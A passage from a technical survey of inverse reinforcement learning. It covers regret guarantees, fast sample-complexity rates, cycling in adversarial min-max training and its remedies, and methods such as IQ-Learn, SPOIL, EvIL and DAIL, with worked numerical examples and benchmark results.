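where D is the largest distance between two permitted weight vectors and G is the largest possible length of gₖ. Choosing η = D/(G√K) makes the right-hand side DG√K. With D = 2 and G = 1, the regret is at most 20 after 100 rounds, or 0.2 per round. With 10,000 rounds and the matching smaller step, it is at most 200, or 0.02 per round. The proof assumes nothing about how the policy player behaves. MWAL's multiplicative update has a similar guarantee, with a better dependence on the number of features.

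Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a guarantee for the learned reward. Their loss L(r) is the highest return plus entropy bonus that any policy can achieve under r, minus the expert's return. If r̄ is the average of the rewards from all K rounds, then

L(r̄) − min L ≤ (reward player's regret + policy player's regret)/K

The proof uses the fact that the payoff is linear in the reward, so any policy's payoff under r̄ is its average payoff over the K rewards. The best fixed policy's average exceeds the average that the policy player achieved by at most the policy player's regret divided by K. That achieved average exceeds the average under the best fixed reward by at most the reward player's regret divided by K, and the best fixed reward's average can't exceed its own loss.

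The policy player's problem is harder because return is not linear in the policy's parameters. The player can solve the reinforcement learning problem almost completely in every round, or it can take small steps, as Shani and colleagues do, with regret of order √K in finite environments. With small steps, the error in the reward falls as 1/√K. This guarantee covers the averaged reward, not the last one, and it doesn't extend to neural networks, whose output is not linear in their weights.

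Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main result describes how error falls with the number of demonstrations, n, and holds whichever optimiser finds the minimum. For linear rewards with an entropy bonus, they prove a rate of 1/n for both the excess relative entropy between the expert's trajectories and the learner's and the squared error in the weights. Earlier bounds on the excess loss fell as 1/√n and grew with the square of the task's length. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many demonstrations, instead of a hundred times as many.

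The improvement comes from the curvature that entropy gives the loss. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly hθ²/2, where θ is the error in a weight and h is the curvature. A finite sample adds a small slope δ, which shifts the minimum by δ/h and raises the true loss by δ²/(2h). Sampling error makes δ about 1/√n, so the extra loss is about 1/n.

When actions have deterministic outcomes and some reward in the class explains the expert, the rate for the weights is provably the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. With random outcomes, a faster rate may be possible. The loss is still convex then, whereas fitting a reward by maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions generally becomes nonconvex. The paper contains no experiments, and its direct bound on the learner's shortfall in return falls only as 1/√n.

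### Players that circle each other

The main criticism of gradient methods in IRL is that two players taking gradient steps may never settle. The standard example is the game

min over x, max over y, of xy

whose solution is x = y = 0. The slope in x is y and the slope in y is x, so simultaneous steps of size 0.1 give

x′ = x − 0.1y and y′ = y + 0.1x

When we square the two updates and add them, the cross terms cancel, leaving x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²), so every step takes the players further from the solution. If they start at (1, 0), a distance of 1 from the solution, they complete one circuit in about 63 steps and end up 1.37 away. If they take turns instead, so that y responds to the new x, the distance stops growing, but they circle forever.

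Imitation can produce this game. If the expert in the two-state world is the hesitant learner, with 0.67 discounted visits to B, the imitation gap is u(0.67 − v), where u is how much more B is worth than A and v is the imitator's discounted visits to B. This is the same game with a change of sign and origin. When MWAL learned from this expert, its weights and policies circled in the same way. Chen and colleagues write that adversarial IRL is often unstable in practice and very sensitive to its settings.

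One remedy is to average the players' positions. Over the first circuit in the example, the average is about (0, −0.06), which is close to the solution even though the players themselves have moved away from it. This is why the guarantees for MWAL and for Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's reduction apply to averages. The step size must shrink as the run gets longer, or the growing spiral eventually moves the average away from the solution too.

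Averaging a neural network's weights from different stages of training is not useful, so practical methods pool the data from those stages instead. EvIL keeps trajectories from all past policies and trains its classifiers on all of them. RAL replays old answers to its judge for the same reason.

Penalties also help. If we add 0.05x² − 0.05y² to the game, which penalizes each player for moving far from zero, the same steps each multiply x² + y² by 0.99² + 0.01 = 0.9901, so the spiral turns inwards. Entropy bonuses and limits on the classifier's slope can have a similar effect in IRL.

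Researchers can also limit how far either player moves in each update. TRPO, which GAIL uses, does this for the policy. Shani and colleagues explain that TRPO is an adaptation of mirror descent, the method behind the regret bounds. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to the reward. They hold the current policy fixed, which gives a substitute objective with the same value and gradient as the true one at the current reward. The two objectives diverge as the reward changes, so Chen and colleagues bound the difference and accept only changes guaranteed to improve the true objective.

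In theory, this rule makes the demonstrations more probable at every step if the policy is exactly optimal for each reward. The practical algorithm, PIRO, approximates the rule with adaptive step sizes. In the reported experiments, PIRO matched or beat existing methods on simulated robots and was much more stable.

### Removing the inner game

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the game by learning one function from which both the policy and the reward follow. The function Q(s, a) estimates the long-run value of an action, including future entropy. For a maximum entropy learner, the best policy has a closed form:

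π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′)), with V(s) = log Σ e^(Q(s, a′))

where the sums run over all actions a′ in state s. The reward follows by subtracting the value of what comes next:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Substituting both into the max-min objective removes the policy player. What remains is a single maximisation over Q, and it is concave in the values of Q, so it has no cycles and no poor local maxima. (Concavity is lost once Q is a neural network.)

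In the two-state world, suppose an expert goes to B two thirds of the time from either state. If Q in state A is 0.69 for going to B and 0 for going to A, the formula gives the expert's probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and V(A) = 1.10. If both Q-values are 1.39 higher in state B, the reward is −0.55 for either action in A and 0.84 for either action in B. The difference is 1.39, as in maximum entropy IRL.

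If the Q-values in B are instead the same as in A, the policy doesn't change, but the reward is now 0.14 for going to B and −0.55 for going to A. Only IQ-Learn's penalty on the reward can distinguish these two explanations. Chen and colleagues show that the rest of its objective is the likelihood of the expert's actions, so without the penalty IQ-Learn would be behavioural cloning.

Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn with a single demonstration per task and access to the environment.

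| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

On Hopper, the correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.99. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on how the environment works, which makes them hard to transfer. With continuous actions, the sum in the policy formula becomes too hard to compute, so a second network must approximate the policy and the updates alternate again.

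Later assessments are less favourable. Chirra and colleagues describe IQ-Learn's results across benchmarks as mixed, with adversarial methods often doing as well or better. In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) object to removing the policy player because the remaining function of Q can be far from smooth, so IQ-Learn needs heavy regularisation. Without entropy, for example, the best policy changes abruptly whenever two actions swap places in the ranking.

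Their alternative, SPOIL, keeps both players and works from recordings alone. Each round, it finds the Q-function that scores the expert's actions highest relative to the learner's, then makes a small multiplicative change to the policy. If Q is linear in known features, the first step takes about as much computation as adding up those features. SPOIL comes within ε of any expert's return using on the order of 1/ε² samples, even if no policy the learner can represent matches the expert. This requires that the chosen features can express the action values of every policy. In experiments, a neural version beat cloning and was competitive with the best existing methods.

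### Evolving one part and training the rest

Some objectives have no usable gradient, even when the rest of the method does. EvIL and DAIL each use evolutionary search for one such objective.

GAIL-style methods reduce interaction with the environment by improving the policy only a little in each round, so the final reward isn't guaranteed to train a new policy from scratch. In EvIL, Sapora and colleagues found that it often can't, even in the original environment. On Ant, retraining on the reward from a standard method produced a negative score. They improved the reward with gradient methods by using several classifiers, keeping old trajectories and occasionally restarting the policy. New policies could then learn from it, though slowly on some tasks.

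EvIL uses evolution to speed up learning. It adds a shaping term, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which can change how fast a policy learns but not which policy is best. The search adds random noise to the parameters of Φ, trains a policy with each noisy version, and scores that version by the area under the policy's training curve. It then moves the parameters towards the versions that scored well. This amounts to estimating a gradient from the scores, and the estimate is noisy.

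The search ran for 300 generations of 64 candidates, or 19,200 partial training runs. On Hopper and Walker, each run covered the first 20% of training, so the total equals 3,840 full runs. Sapora and colleagues accept that on a real robot the search would take more training than it saves, and recommend it where a simulator that needs little compute is available. The shaping term made learning markedly faster on all the tasks, and on Hopper and Humanoid the new policies matched or beat the expert. It also helped when 5% of actions were random and when the robot's limbs had different lengths. Learning slowed on three of the four tasks when Φ was the expert's own value function instead.

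DAIL searches only for the formula that converts the classifier's output, D, into a reward. Gradients still train the classifier and the policy. Chirra and colleagues scored each candidate formula by the Wasserstein distance between the expert's behaviour and that of a policy trained with that formula. On the game used for the search, the best formula reduced this distance by 20% compared with GAIL.

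The result doesn't appear to be due to chance. A second search on the same game found formulas of nearly the same shape, and DAIL's formula was among the top five in a search on a different game. The formula is the product of D and D²/(D² + (1 − D)²), and each factor alone did worse. It also beat GAIL's formula on the original game when Chirra and colleagues changed the reinforcement learning algorithm. Users can copy it as one line of code without repeating the search, whereas EvIL has to evolve a new shaping term for each learned reward.
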